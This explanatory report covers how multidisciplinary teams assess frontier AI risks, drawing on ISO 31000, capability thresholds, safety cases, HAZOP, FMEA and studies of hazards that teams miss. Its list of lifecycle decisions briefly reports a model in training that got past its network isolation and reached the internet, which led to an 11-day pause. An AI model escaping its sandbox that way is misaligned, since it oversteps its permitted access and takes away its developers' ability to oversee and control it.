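# Multidisciplinary teams for assessing the risks of frontier AI: who sits on them, how they work and how they are organised

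## What a frontier AI risk assessment has to decide

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and the models inside them. A few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 such companies have published policies on how they will look for severe dangers in a new model and what they will do if they find one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve of these policies. The dangers covered include help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Assessing a model's risks means finding out what harm it could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, early enough for someone to act on the answer.

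Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions. A customer gives the agent a programming job, and it writes and runs code on the customer's computers for up to five days without supervision. The company expects 200,000 such runs a year. The company, the agent and all their numbers are fictional, both here and later in this report.

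### The basic terms

The agent is a learned system, which means its behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules its makers wrote. A simple spam filter blocks any message that contains a word from a list, and anyone can read the list to see what the filter will block. A learned spam filter has no such list to read, because its behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings that were adjusted in training on many sorted emails.

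Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the dictionary of electrotechnical standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". OPSS, the UK's product safety office, uses the same wording and notes that it covers products, substances, processes and premises. By that definition the whole agent is a hazard, which is too broad to help an analyst. It is more useful to define a hazard narrowly, as a state or condition that can lead to harm. For example, the agent holding a password that lets it delete a customer's live database is a hazard, even on a day when nothing goes wrong. A failure mode is one particular way in which a part or a system can go wrong. For example, a customer tells the agent to clear out old test data, and the agent mistakes the live data for test data and deletes it.

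Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Electropedia's *risk* (2013) defines it this way, as does most safety engineering. Losing a database once a day is a much greater risk than losing one once a year, though the harm is the same each time. Business standards use the word more loosely. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be a good one. The safety definition counts only harm. Under ISO's definition, losing customers to a rival because of a late release is a risk in the same sense as a customer losing a database, so an AI company may list both in one table.

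### The five stages, and what an AI company does at each

Any organisation can use ISO 31000, the risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but no company can be certified as complying with it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adapts the standard's process to AI in five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Communication, monitoring and record-keeping run alongside all five. ISO calls the last stage "treatment", which also includes passing a risk to someone else or accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues leave out those two options because neither makes anyone safer.

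In planning, the company decides what it will assess and how much risk would be too much. For a general-purpose system, even the scope is hard to define. The company has to write down both its intended uses and the misuse it can foresee. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not go through misuse scenarios systematically. With the coding agent, someone has to decide whether the assessment covers only the company's own servers or also the customers' machines, where the damage would happen.

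The next decision is the risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company commits not to exceed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses aviation as its model. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance. They argue that a company without one still has a tolerance implied by the safeguards it chose, but outsiders can't tell what it is. They would prefer regulators to set the figure. In the coding agent example, the tolerance is one destroyed customer database a year.

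Identification is the search for what could go wrong. Older industries have set procedures for it, such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Campos and colleagues propose that an AI company start from published catalogues of AI risks and drop an entry only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. The company would then do open-ended red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully, without a fixed list of categories. Such a list could miss, in their example, the growth in how much text a model can take in at once. An assessment that covers only what a model learned in training will miss the risk that it becomes dangerous once a user gives it the right documents.

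Analysis puts a size on each risk. The usual method is to write out a path to harm step by step and estimate each step. Nuclear and aviation engineers work in both directions, with event trees that run forward from a first mishap and fault trees that run backward from the harm. (System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, looks instead at how control over a system can fail.) For the lost database the path might go like this:

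- In one run in 500, the agent mistakes live data for test data and tries to delete it.
- In one in ten of those runs, it holds a password that lets the deletion through.
- In one in ten of the runs that remain, the customer has no usable backup.

Multiplying these fractions gives one lost database in 50,000 runs, or four a year. The hard part is estimating the fractions. One comes from testing the model, another from knowing how customers hand out passwords, and the last from knowing how they keep backups. Each fraction also has to hold for the runs that reached that step, rather than for all runs. Customers who are careless with passwords are probably careless with backups too, in which case one in ten is too low for the backup fraction and more than four databases would be lost a year.

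Evaluation compares the estimate with the tolerance. The estimate of four a year exceeds the tolerance of one, so the risk is unacceptable as it stands. The term can confuse newcomers because AI companies usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which is part of what ISO calls analysis.

Mitigation reduces the risk to an acceptable level. For example, the company's software could copy a database to a place the agent cannot reach before any deletion goes through. If $R$ is the expected number of losses a year without this safeguard and $T$ is the tolerance, the safeguard has to prevent a share of at least $1 - T/R$ of them. With a tolerance of one loss a year, that share is three quarters when $R$ is four, and nine tenths if heavier use raises $R$ to ten. Campos and colleagues generalise this relation by pairing a "key risk indicator", a measurable sign of danger such as a model's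 score on a task, with a "key control indicator", a measurable sign that the safeguards work. Once the tolerance and one indicator are set, they determine the other. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so in practice a company can vary only how capable a model it builds.

### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Instead of a numerical tolerance, most companies have capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. METR found them in nine of the twelve policies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber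 threshold* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from a high-level goal alone. GPT-6 Astra became the first model at that level in September 2026. Models at that level can still be released. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which is also Critical, to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for Astra.

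A threshold only approximates risk. One based on ability alone misses the fact that the same ability is more dangerous when ten million people can use it than when ten can. A threshold is also only as reliable as the measurement behind it. OpenAI has proposed that all developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company's preferred measure, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

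A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case differs from a list of tests that a model has passed because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the position that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. For the coding agent, the top claim might be that customers will lose no more than one database a year. Claims about how often the agent errs and how often the copying safeguard works would support it, each with its own evidence, and a critic could attack any of them separately. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it wants structured safety documentation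 before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody planned.

### The assessment and the decisions that rest on it

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, follow ISO in dividing risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, whose results then inform decisions about treatment. In NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, an Australian guide to the same standard, evaluation already includes deciding what action to take, if any. A workable approach is to split evaluation between two groups. The assessment team reports how the expected harm compares with the company's tolerance, for example four lost databases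 a year against a tolerance of one, and how sure it is. People who also answer for the company's revenue and customers then decide whether to delay, pay for the safeguard or ship anyway. At OpenAI, an advisory group recommends and the leadership approves or rejects. If the same people do both jobs, their wish to ship can bias the estimate, and nobody can tell afterwards whether they honestly misjudged the risk or chose to take it.

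The decisions themselves come at different points in a model's life:

- Whether to start or continue training. On September 20, 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got past its network isolation and reached the internet, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.
- Whether to use the model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats work by the company's own employees as a stage between research and release, and a model needs a safety review to enter it.
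- Whether to release it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.
- Whether to restrict it, to certain customers or certain tasks, or to access through the company's servers.
- Whether to withdraw it after release. This option disappears once a company publishes the model's weights, the numerical settings that make it work, since anyone may have kept a copy.

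The same model can pass at one of these points and fail at another. The coding agent may be acceptable on an isolated test machine but not on a customer's network. Experts widely accept that assessment has to start early. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that companies should assess risk before deployment, and 94% agreed that they should also do so before training.

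### Why one specialist cannot do the work

Biological weapons are among the dangers the policies cover most often. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold, as METR quotes it, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Deciding whether a model meets that threshold takes a surprising number of people.

A machine learning engineer has to get the model's best performance out of it, because a poorly run test makes a capable model look harmless. The engineer cannot tell whether the answers are right, so a biologist has to read them. Even correct written answers do not by themselves give anyone a weapon. In one scenario in Meta's policy, small groups with low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Judging whether written advice would get anyone that far takes years of laboratory experience,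 which a biologist who works mainly at a computer may not have.

The policies in METR's comparison define "novice" differently. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, Anthropic's policy at the time gave an undergraduate science degree as its example, and Google DeepMind goes by the attacker's resources. A specialist in terrorism or intelligence might know which of these people exist in any number and what else would stop them. The comparison with the tools of 2021 also requires skill in designing experiments, because it takes a trial in which some people have the model and others do not. Anthropic ran trials of this kind with novices for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model.

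All of that concerns likelihood. Assessing severity requires an epidemiologist, who can estimate how far a disease would spread. Security engineers can assess whether the safeguards would hold, because they know how users get around filters and how thieves might copy the model's weights and run it without filters.

These judgements also depend on one another, like the fractions in the database example. The biologist cannot say whether an answer is useful without knowing which attacker would read it, and the designer of the trial has to learn from the laboratory scientist which step is hard enough to be worth testing. The basic argument for having these experts work as a team is that a company could commission a separate report from each of them and still get the wrong answer, even if every report was correct on its own assumptions.

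## How hazard analysis teams are built and run in engineering

Chemical companies have brought together experts from different fields to look for hazards since the 1960s. Their best-known method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies set guide words to each section of a design to find harmful deviations. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, trace it to 1963 and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British company, where a group of three met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a planned phenol plant. They started with a technique called critical examination, which asked what alternatives the designers had, and later asked how the plant could deviate from what the designers intended.

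The international standard for HAZOP studies is IEC 61882. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) reproduces the first edition word for word. The second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), replaced the first. Both editions divide a study into the same four stages: definition, preparation, examination, and documentation with follow-up.

### A HAZOP from start to finish

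The manager responsible for a project usually starts the study, appoints its leader and agrees the scope with them. The scope sets the boundaries of the system and the kinds of problems the team will look for. Before the first meeting, someone with enough authority takes responsibility for making sure the company acts on the recommendations.

BSI says the best time for a HAZOP is just before the design is frozen, when there is enough detail to answer the team's questions and changes are still fairly cheap. Companies often start too early. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013), a practitioner in New Zealand, writes that the guide words then expose gaps in the design, the engineers start filling them, and the HAZOP turns into a design review. He thinks people cannot check whether a design will work, as a design review requires, while also trying to break it, as a HAZOP requires. In his experience,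 the two most common reasons for a failed HAZOP are too little time and a poor or missing design review beforehand.

To prepare, the leader gets accurate drawings and has someone who knows the design divide them into parts, which chemical engineers call nodes. A part can be a pipe, a vessel or a step in a procedure. Each part must be small enough for the team to state its design intent, meaning what the designers want it to do. Complex or very hazardous systems need smaller parts.

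Suppose a plant has a stirred reactor that already holds one chemical. A pump feeds in a second chemical, dissolved in a solvent. The two react and give off heat, which cold water in a jacket around the reactor carries away. One part of this plant is the feed line, and its design intent is to deliver the solution from the storage tank to the reactor at 10 litres a minute. The team can break that intent into four elements: the material (the solution), the activity (pumping), the source (the tank) and the destination (the reactor). It then applies the guide words to each element, or to a measurable feature of it such as flow or temperature.

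| Guide word | General meaning | Example in the feed line |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing that the designers intended happens | No solution reaches the reactor |
| More | A quantity is too high | Solution arrives faster than 10 litres a minute |
| Less | A quantity is too low | Solution arrives too slowly |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Water comes in with the solution |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | Solvent arrives without the chemical |
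| Reverse | The opposite happens | The reactor's contents flow back into the tank |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The pump delivers a different chemical |

Four more guide words cover timing and order: early, late, before and after. Using "before", the team might ask what happens if the feed starts before the stirrer. The second chemical could then collect unmixed and react all at once when an operator switched the stirrer on.

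Seven guide words and four elements make 28 combinations for this one line. A medium-sized plant with around 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping takes about 40 meetings. The team skips combinations that make no sense, and in the 2016 edition the leader generally chooses the useful ones in advance. *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), by the process safety consultancy Primatech, calls this standard practice but warns that the team should still be able to add its own combinations, because US regulators expect team members to take part in everything and may otherwise cite the company for a violation.

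When a deviation is credible, the team traces it back to its causes and forward to its consequences, then lists the existing safeguards. BSI warns that an existing safeguard is no reason to stop exploring a hazard or to leave it out of the record. Feltoe wants the designer to start by assuming that the safeguards have failed, and to assess them only after the team has found the hazards.

The leader sums up each discussion and the recorder enters the summary in a worksheet. The columns vary slightly between companies. Those below follow Haugen and Rausand, who also list control faults among the usual causes of "more flow". The entries are fictional.

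| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference number | 14 |
| Guide word | More (flow) |
| Deviation | Solution enters the reactor faster than 10 litres a minute |
| Possible causes | (a) Flow meter reads low, so the controller opens the valve further. (b) Operator leaves the bypass around the meter and valve open after start-up. |
| Consequences | Above 15 litres a minute, the reaction gives off heat faster than the jacket removes it. Temperature and pressure rise, and the vessel may burst. |
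| Safeguards | High-flow alarm; pressure relief valve |
| Actions required | (a) Check whether the relief valve can cope with 25 litres a minute, the most the line can deliver. (b) The alarm takes its reading from the same meter as the controller: review. |
| Actions allocated to | (a) Process engineer. (b) Instrument engineer. |

The alarm is a good reason to follow Feltoe's advice. The reactor appears to have two safeguards against too much flow, but if the meter reads low, the valve will open and the alarm will stay silent, leaving only one safeguard. A team that stopped the discussion once somebody mentioned the alarm would have missed this.

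A company can record every combination the team considered or only those that revealed a problem. The shorter record is easier to use, but it doesn't show whether the team dismissed a possibility such as reverse flow or never considered it, so a later team may have to repeat the work.

At the end, the team agrees on a report or records why it could not. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition adds a sign-off by the leader and a representative of management. The leader usually cannot make the company carry out the recommendations, so the manager needs to give someone that job at the start. BSI also advises the manager to consider calling the team back before the company makes significant changes, because a fix can create a new hazard. For example, a bigger relief valve on the reactor would release more hot vapour, and someone has to check where it would go.

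### Who sits on the team

BSI lists six roles: study leader, recorder, designer, user, maintainer and specialists. It always calls for the designer's and user's viewpoints, and adds the maintainer's when the study requires it.

The designer explains what the plant should do and how it would respond to a deviation. In the worksheet example, the designer knew that the jacket can handle up to 15 litres a minute and that the line can deliver 25. Without those figures, the team could not have judged whether a deviation would be a nuisance or cause an explosion. Designers also know which parts of the drawings are out of date.

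The user, who in a chemical plant is usually an operator, knows how people run the plant in practice. The operator raised the possibility of the open bypass, having seen colleagues open it to speed up a start-up and then forget about it. Drawings don't show that habit. A team without an operator tends to assume that everyone follows the instructions.

The maintenance technician knows how equipment ages. The designer may assume a flow meter is accurate, while the technician who cleans it knows that crystals build up inside and make it read low. Without the technician, the team might rate a false reading as unlikely. Maintenance also has its own hazards, such as someone opening a pipe that is still under pressure.

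Specialists join for the parts of the study that need them. A reaction chemist, for example, might point out that above a certain temperature a second reaction starts and gives off more gas than the relief valve can handle. Feltoe warns against simply having specialists on call. A specialist who joins only to answer questions depends on somebody else to think of them, so does not help to find deviations.

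The recorder keeps the worksheet and needs to understand the discussion well enough to write down what the engineers meant. If an entry reads only "check alarm", the instrument engineer might test the alarm, find that it works and close the action, even if the team meant something else. Feltoe thinks a young engineer makes a better recorder than an administrator, and that the recorder should be ready to slow the meeting down.

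The study leader, or facilitator, is responsible for the method, which includes choosing the guide words, deciding when the team has finished with a deviation and making sure that quiet people speak. Feltoe wants a facilitator who knows enough engineering to follow the design and has the stamina to give the last guide word as much care as the first. The team should supply the design expertise. Without a facilitator, the most confident engineers can easily dominate a HAZOP and steer it towards the parts that interest them.

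### How the facilitator runs the meetings

The 2001 edition recommends the smallest team that has the necessary skills, generally at least four people and rarely more than seven, because larger teams work more slowly. IEC deleted those numbers in 2016, and Primatech presumes it did so to avoid setting a norm that would be wrong for some studies. The 2016 edition says the team should cover every relevant area of knowledge, and that suppliers and manufacturers may need to attend. Four to seven people is still a reasonable guide for one session, provided that specialists can come and go. If an outside contractor designed the system, the team needs people from both the contractor and the client.

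Haugen and Rausand limit a session to two hours. Feltoe suggests running the first session of the day for an hour and a half, taking a break every hour after that and finishing at three in the afternoon. He would schedule a five-day study across a weekend. Tired people stop responding, and the facilitator can mistake their silence for agreement that a deviation is harmless.

The facilitator should be independent of the design because the job involves pressing people on its weaknesses. A designer who facilitates has a reason to accept "that can't happen" as an answer, and a project manager has a reason to avoid findings that cost money. Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies* says that someone too close to the project may not direct the team objectively. The facilitator usually needs independence only from the project. Feltoe accepts someone from elsewhere in the same company unless nobody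 there is suitable, or the study needs someone independent of both the company and its contractor.

Independence also helps when a senior person dominates the room, especially if that person is the facilitator's boss. Feltoe suggests putting questions to named people, or asking the dominant person to take the notes. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* says that the method needs a lot of ideas, and that people stop offering them if their colleagues criticise each one.

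Many facilitators separate finding problems from solving them. If the team stops to redesign an alarm, it has less time to examine the rest of the plant. A quick fix also gets less scrutiny than the original design did, and the people who thought of it may be slow to see its faults. Teams are still drawn to solving problems on the spot, because engineers like doing it and a HAZOP may be the only time all the right people are in the same room. Feltoe recommends that the team record a solution if it is obvious and everyone agrees, and otherwise move on.

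The standard now gives slightly more weight to solutions. The 2001 edition treats them as secondary, to be recorded if someone suggests one. The 2016 edition still does not make them a primary objective, but it calls for recommendations where appropriate. The worksheet entry about the relief valve fits either edition, because it assigns a specific question to a named person and leaves the choice of valve for later.

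Even a well-run HAZOP team can miss a hazard that arises only when several parts interact, because the method examines one part at a time. The team can also examine only what appears in the drawings. IEC's 2016 edition partly makes up for this with a final check of the whole system against a checklist. HAZOP also defines deviations relative to a stated intent, which is harder to write down for a learned system than for a feed line.

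### What US law requires of the team

IEC 61882 is guidance, but US federal law requires hazard analysis at some sites. OSHA's workplace safety rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) covers sites that hold more than set amounts of dangerous substances, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas. Employers there must carry out a "process hazard analysis" using HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees, checklists, "what-if" questions or an equivalent method.

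Paragraph (e)(4) requires the team to have expertise in engineering and process operations. At least one employee on the team must have experience and knowledge specific to the process under study, and one member must know the analysis method being used. The rule does not specify a team size, mention a recorder or a maintainer, or require the facilitator to be independent of the design. A company could therefore satisfy (e)(4) with a team that BSI would consider incomplete. According to J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, the Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule uses the same wording.

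The requirement for an employee who knows the process is probably the most valuable, because a company in a hurry would be most likely to drop it. An outside consultant can supply the engineering and the method but has never worked at the plant. OSHA also requires employers to consult employees and their representatives on how to conduct the analysis, and to give them access to the results. Inspectors usually check this by asking for the names of employees who took part and interviewing them, according to Louisiana Law Blog.

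OSHA's requirements for follow-up go further than IEC's advice. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations in good time, document how it did so, write a schedule for the resulting actions and tell affected workers about them. A team with the same qualifications must update the analysis at least every five years, and the employer must keep the records for as long as the process exists.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

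In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team takes each part of a system and asks how it could fail and how that would affect the whole. A HAZOP team starts with a deviation and looks for both its causes and its effects. The two methods work well together. If a HAZOP shows that a piece of equipment is critical, BSI suggests doing an FMEA of it. In the fictional plant, that would be the flow meter.

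Car makers and their suppliers use FMEA heavily. Two trade bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the Verband der Automobilindustrie (VDA) in Germany, published the industry's current handbook in 2019. PTC, a software company, lists the handbook's seven steps as planning, structure analysis, functional analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. For the flow meter, the team would list its components (structure), write down what each one does (function) and work out how each could stop doing it (failure). It would then score the failures (risk), decide what to change (optimisation) and write up the result (documentation).

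Besides a facilitator, an FMEA team needs someone who knows the whole product in use to judge how bad a failure would be. It also needs the designer, ideally with repair records at hand, to judge how often the cause will arise, and a test or quality engineer to judge whether the company would notice the problem in time. The *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, from the VDA's quality management centre (VDA QMC, 2023), lists collaboration between the team, management, customers and suppliers as one of the most important changes in the optimisation step. Such collaboration helps because a supplier, for example, may know how its sensor fails but not that a customer has connected an alarm to it.

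The team gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence and detection. Detection runs the opposite way from what most people expect. As AIAG and VDA (2019) set it out, a 10 means a very low ability to detect the problem. Until 2019, AIAG's method was to multiply the three into a risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

Suppose the team scores the low-reading meter 10 for severity (because the vessel may burst), 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection. The RPN is 10 × 4 × 7 = 280. Adding a second meter would reveal the fault when the two readings disagreed, which might lower the detection score to 2 and the RPN to 80. The team would calculate the RPN for every failure and start with the highest.

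The scores rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose each step up the occurrence scale means ten times as many failures. Going from 2 to 3 then raises the RPN by half, while going from 8 to 9 raises it by only an eighth. The RPN is therefore not a true measurement of risk, because its size depends on an arbitrary numbering of the scale.

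Multiplying also lets a good score on one scale offset a terrible score on another. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure that scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one that scores 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240. The company catches nearly all the products with the first failure, but one that escapes can kill a customer. Most products with the second failure reach customers and cause a minor annoyance. The older approach partly addressed this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, but that rule didn't cover a severity of 8.

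AIAG (2019) announced that a method called Action Priority would replace the RPN. The team still gives the same three scores, but uses a table to convert the combination into a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most in the table, then occurrence, then detection, so a potentially fatal failure ranks above a minor one. If the priority is high, the team has to find an action or justify in writing why the existing controls are enough. AIAG (2020) clarified in a list of corrections to the handbook that the priority stays the same if nobody acts. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, also introduced the method.

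Action Priority is better than the RPN for deciding what to work on first. Like the RPN, it does not estimate risk, so it cannot show whether the flow meter will cause one burst vessel in ten years or one in a thousand years. It also depends on the same three judgements. If nobody on the team has ever cleaned the meter, they may score occurrence at 1 when it should be 4, and the table will give too low a priority.

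## How many hazards such teams find and miss

A team's worksheets don't record the hazards it missed, so counting them requires a second list, either from another team that analysed the same system or from accidents that happened. Companies seldom pay for the same analysis twice, and Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, called such evaluations "quite uncommon". The few that exist suggest that a competent team finds most hazards, but that comparing two similar teams can make both look better than they are.

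### Two contractors with the same job

The UK Ministry of Defence paid two contractors to compete for the same equipment order, and both had to analyse the equipment's hazards. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes the equipment only as a medium-cost system fitted to a mobile platform on land. The contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and their analysts had similar levels of skill. Both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. One contractor spent 344 hours and the other 350 on three tasks that included drawing up the first list of hazards, so a difference in time cannot explain why either of them missed something.

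Independent safety auditors compared the two lists halfway through this phase of the project and again at the end. A different auditor made each comparison, and the second did not see the first one's results. Some entries were easy to match, such as "exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level". Others were harder, as when one contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, and the other wrote only "human error". Some entries had no match. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation, though both hazards look obvious in hindsight.

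At the end, the first contractor had 40 hazards and the second had 41, with 35 in common, for a total of 46 different hazards. To estimate how many both had missed, Caseley and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, tags them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

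Here the first contractor's hazards are the tagged fish and the second contractor's are the new catch. Of the 41 hazards in the new catch, 35 were also on the first list, so the first contractor had apparently found 85% of what there was to find. If 40 hazards are 85% of the total, the total is about 46.9:

$$N = \frac{N_1 \times N_2}{N_{12}} = \frac{40 \times 41}{35} \approx 46.9$$

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are the lengths of the two lists, and $N_{12}$ is the number of hazards on both. By the same reasoning, the second contractor found 35 of the first contractor's 40 hazards, or 88%. The estimated number of hazards that neither contractor found is less than one.

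The lists had matched much less well at the midpoint:

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on the first contractor's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on the second contractor's list | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found in all | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated share the first contractor found | 67% | 85% |
| Estimated share the second contractor found | 49% | 88% |

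The midpoint figures leave out some optional features that the customer later dropped. With those features included, the estimated total was 83.6, and each contractor had found only about half of that.

Caseley and colleagues think the figures improved because the analyses had matured. That is plausible, but at the midpoint the contractors had already listed 56 different hazards, nine more than the estimated total at the end. Changes to the designs may have removed some hazards, and the contractors may have merged some entries. The second auditor may also have matched entries more generously than the first. The estimate depends heavily on an auditor's judgement of whether two entries describe the same hazard. If a stricter auditor had accepted only 30 matches at the end, the estimated total would have been 40 × 41 / 30, or about 55, and the estimated number that both contractors missed would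 have been about four instead of about one.

The contractors agreed less about how severe the hazards were. They gave the same severity grade to 23 of the 35 hazards they both found. They differed by one grade on seven, by two grades on three and by three grades on two, which one contractor called negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation. For example, one design used more toxic materials, so the same hazard could do more harm. The ministry still used the comparison to tell the winning contractor about some of the hazards it might have missed.

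### Teams that analyse the same kind of plant

Chemical companies often run the same process at several sites, each with its own hazard analysis. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019) compared the hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs) for two such processes and found that a hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's analysis as in all of them. The teams also differed in how they applied the method, their estimates of likelihood and consequences, and their recommendations.

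A rough calculation puts this well below the contractors' 85%. If a process runs at four sites and each team has the same chance $p$ of finding any given hazard, all four teams find it with probability $p^4$, and exactly one finds it with probability $4p(1-p)^3$. The two are equal when $p$ is about 61%. The real figure may be higher, because a hazard that only one team listed may exist only at that site. Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge that "identical" plants rarely are identical. The calculation also ignores that some hazards are easier to spot than others.

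Teams seem to agree more when identifying the worst accidents. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report on seven European teams that analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important events. The teams disagreed widely about likelihood. One expected the connection between a truck and its unloading arm to fail about once in 270 years, and another about once in 6.7 million years.

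Wording can also make teams' findings seem more different than they are. In *Four perspectives on safety analysis* (2020), four Nordic companies analysed the same system but used different terms even when they had found the same problem, which made their results hard to compare.

### Hazards that both teams miss

Comparing two teams' lists will reveal any hazard that only one of them found. Hazards that both teams missed are more dangerous, and capture-recapture can estimate their number only if the teams err independently, meaning that one team finding a hazard doesn't make the other any more likely to have found it. Caseley and colleagues give the example of one team that finds 30 hazards and another that finds 20, all of them on the first team's list. The formula gives a total of 30, so the first team appears to have found everything. It may have, but the second team may also have done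 a cursory job and picked up only the easy hazards that any team would have found.

To see how large the error can be, suppose a plant has 100 hazards, of which 60 are easy to spot and 40 are hard. A team of chemical engineers finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 54 + 4 = 58 in total. The company then hires a second team, and the table shows the average result for each of three possible teams.

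| Second team | Hazards it finds | Hazards on both lists | Different hazards found in all | Estimated total (true total: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training: finds 90% of the easy hazards and 10% of the hard ones | 58 | 49 | 67 | 69 |
| Broader training: finds half of each | 50 | 29 | 79 | 100 |
| Opposite strengths: finds 10% of the easy hazards and 90% of the hard ones | 42 | 9 | 91 | 271 |

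With two teams of the same training, each finds 49 of the other's 58 hazards, so each appears to have found 84% of all the hazards. This is almost the same as the defence contractors' score, but each of these teams has really found only 58%. The company would think that about two hazards remained when there were 33.

The general relation is:

$$\text{estimated total} \approx \text{true total} \times \frac{\overline{p_1} \times \overline{p_2}}{\overline{p_1 p_2}}$$

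Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two teams' chances of finding a particular hazard, and a bar means the average over all hazards. If the same hazards are easy for both teams, the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages, so the estimate is too low. In the first row of the table, the fraction is 0.58 × 0.58 / 0.49, or about 0.69.

The team with broader training finds fewer hazards than a second team of chemical engineers would, but it adds 12 more to the joint list and makes the estimate correct. The team with opposite strengths makes the estimate far too high. That error is much less dangerous than an estimate that is too low, because it leads the company to keep looking for hazards when it might otherwise stop.

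The contractors in the defence study shared a standard, a method and a type of analyst, which made the comparison fair but makes it doubtful that their misses were independent. Two teams of machine learning engineers assessing the coding agent from the first section would have the same problem. Both would probably list the agent mistaking live data for test data, but both might fail to realise that customers who are careless with passwords tend to have poor backups. Their matching lists would then reassure the company for no good reason.

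### Checking the lists against accidents

Accidents provide a check on a hazard analysis that does not depend on what any analyst thought of. Suokas proposed three measures of such an analysis. He had several analysts examine the same object separately, compared the results with those of other methods, and compared them with reports of real accidents. The HAZOP results below come from a summary by Caseley and colleagues.

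| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards one team found, divided by all hazards found in the experiment | 100% in only one of three studies |
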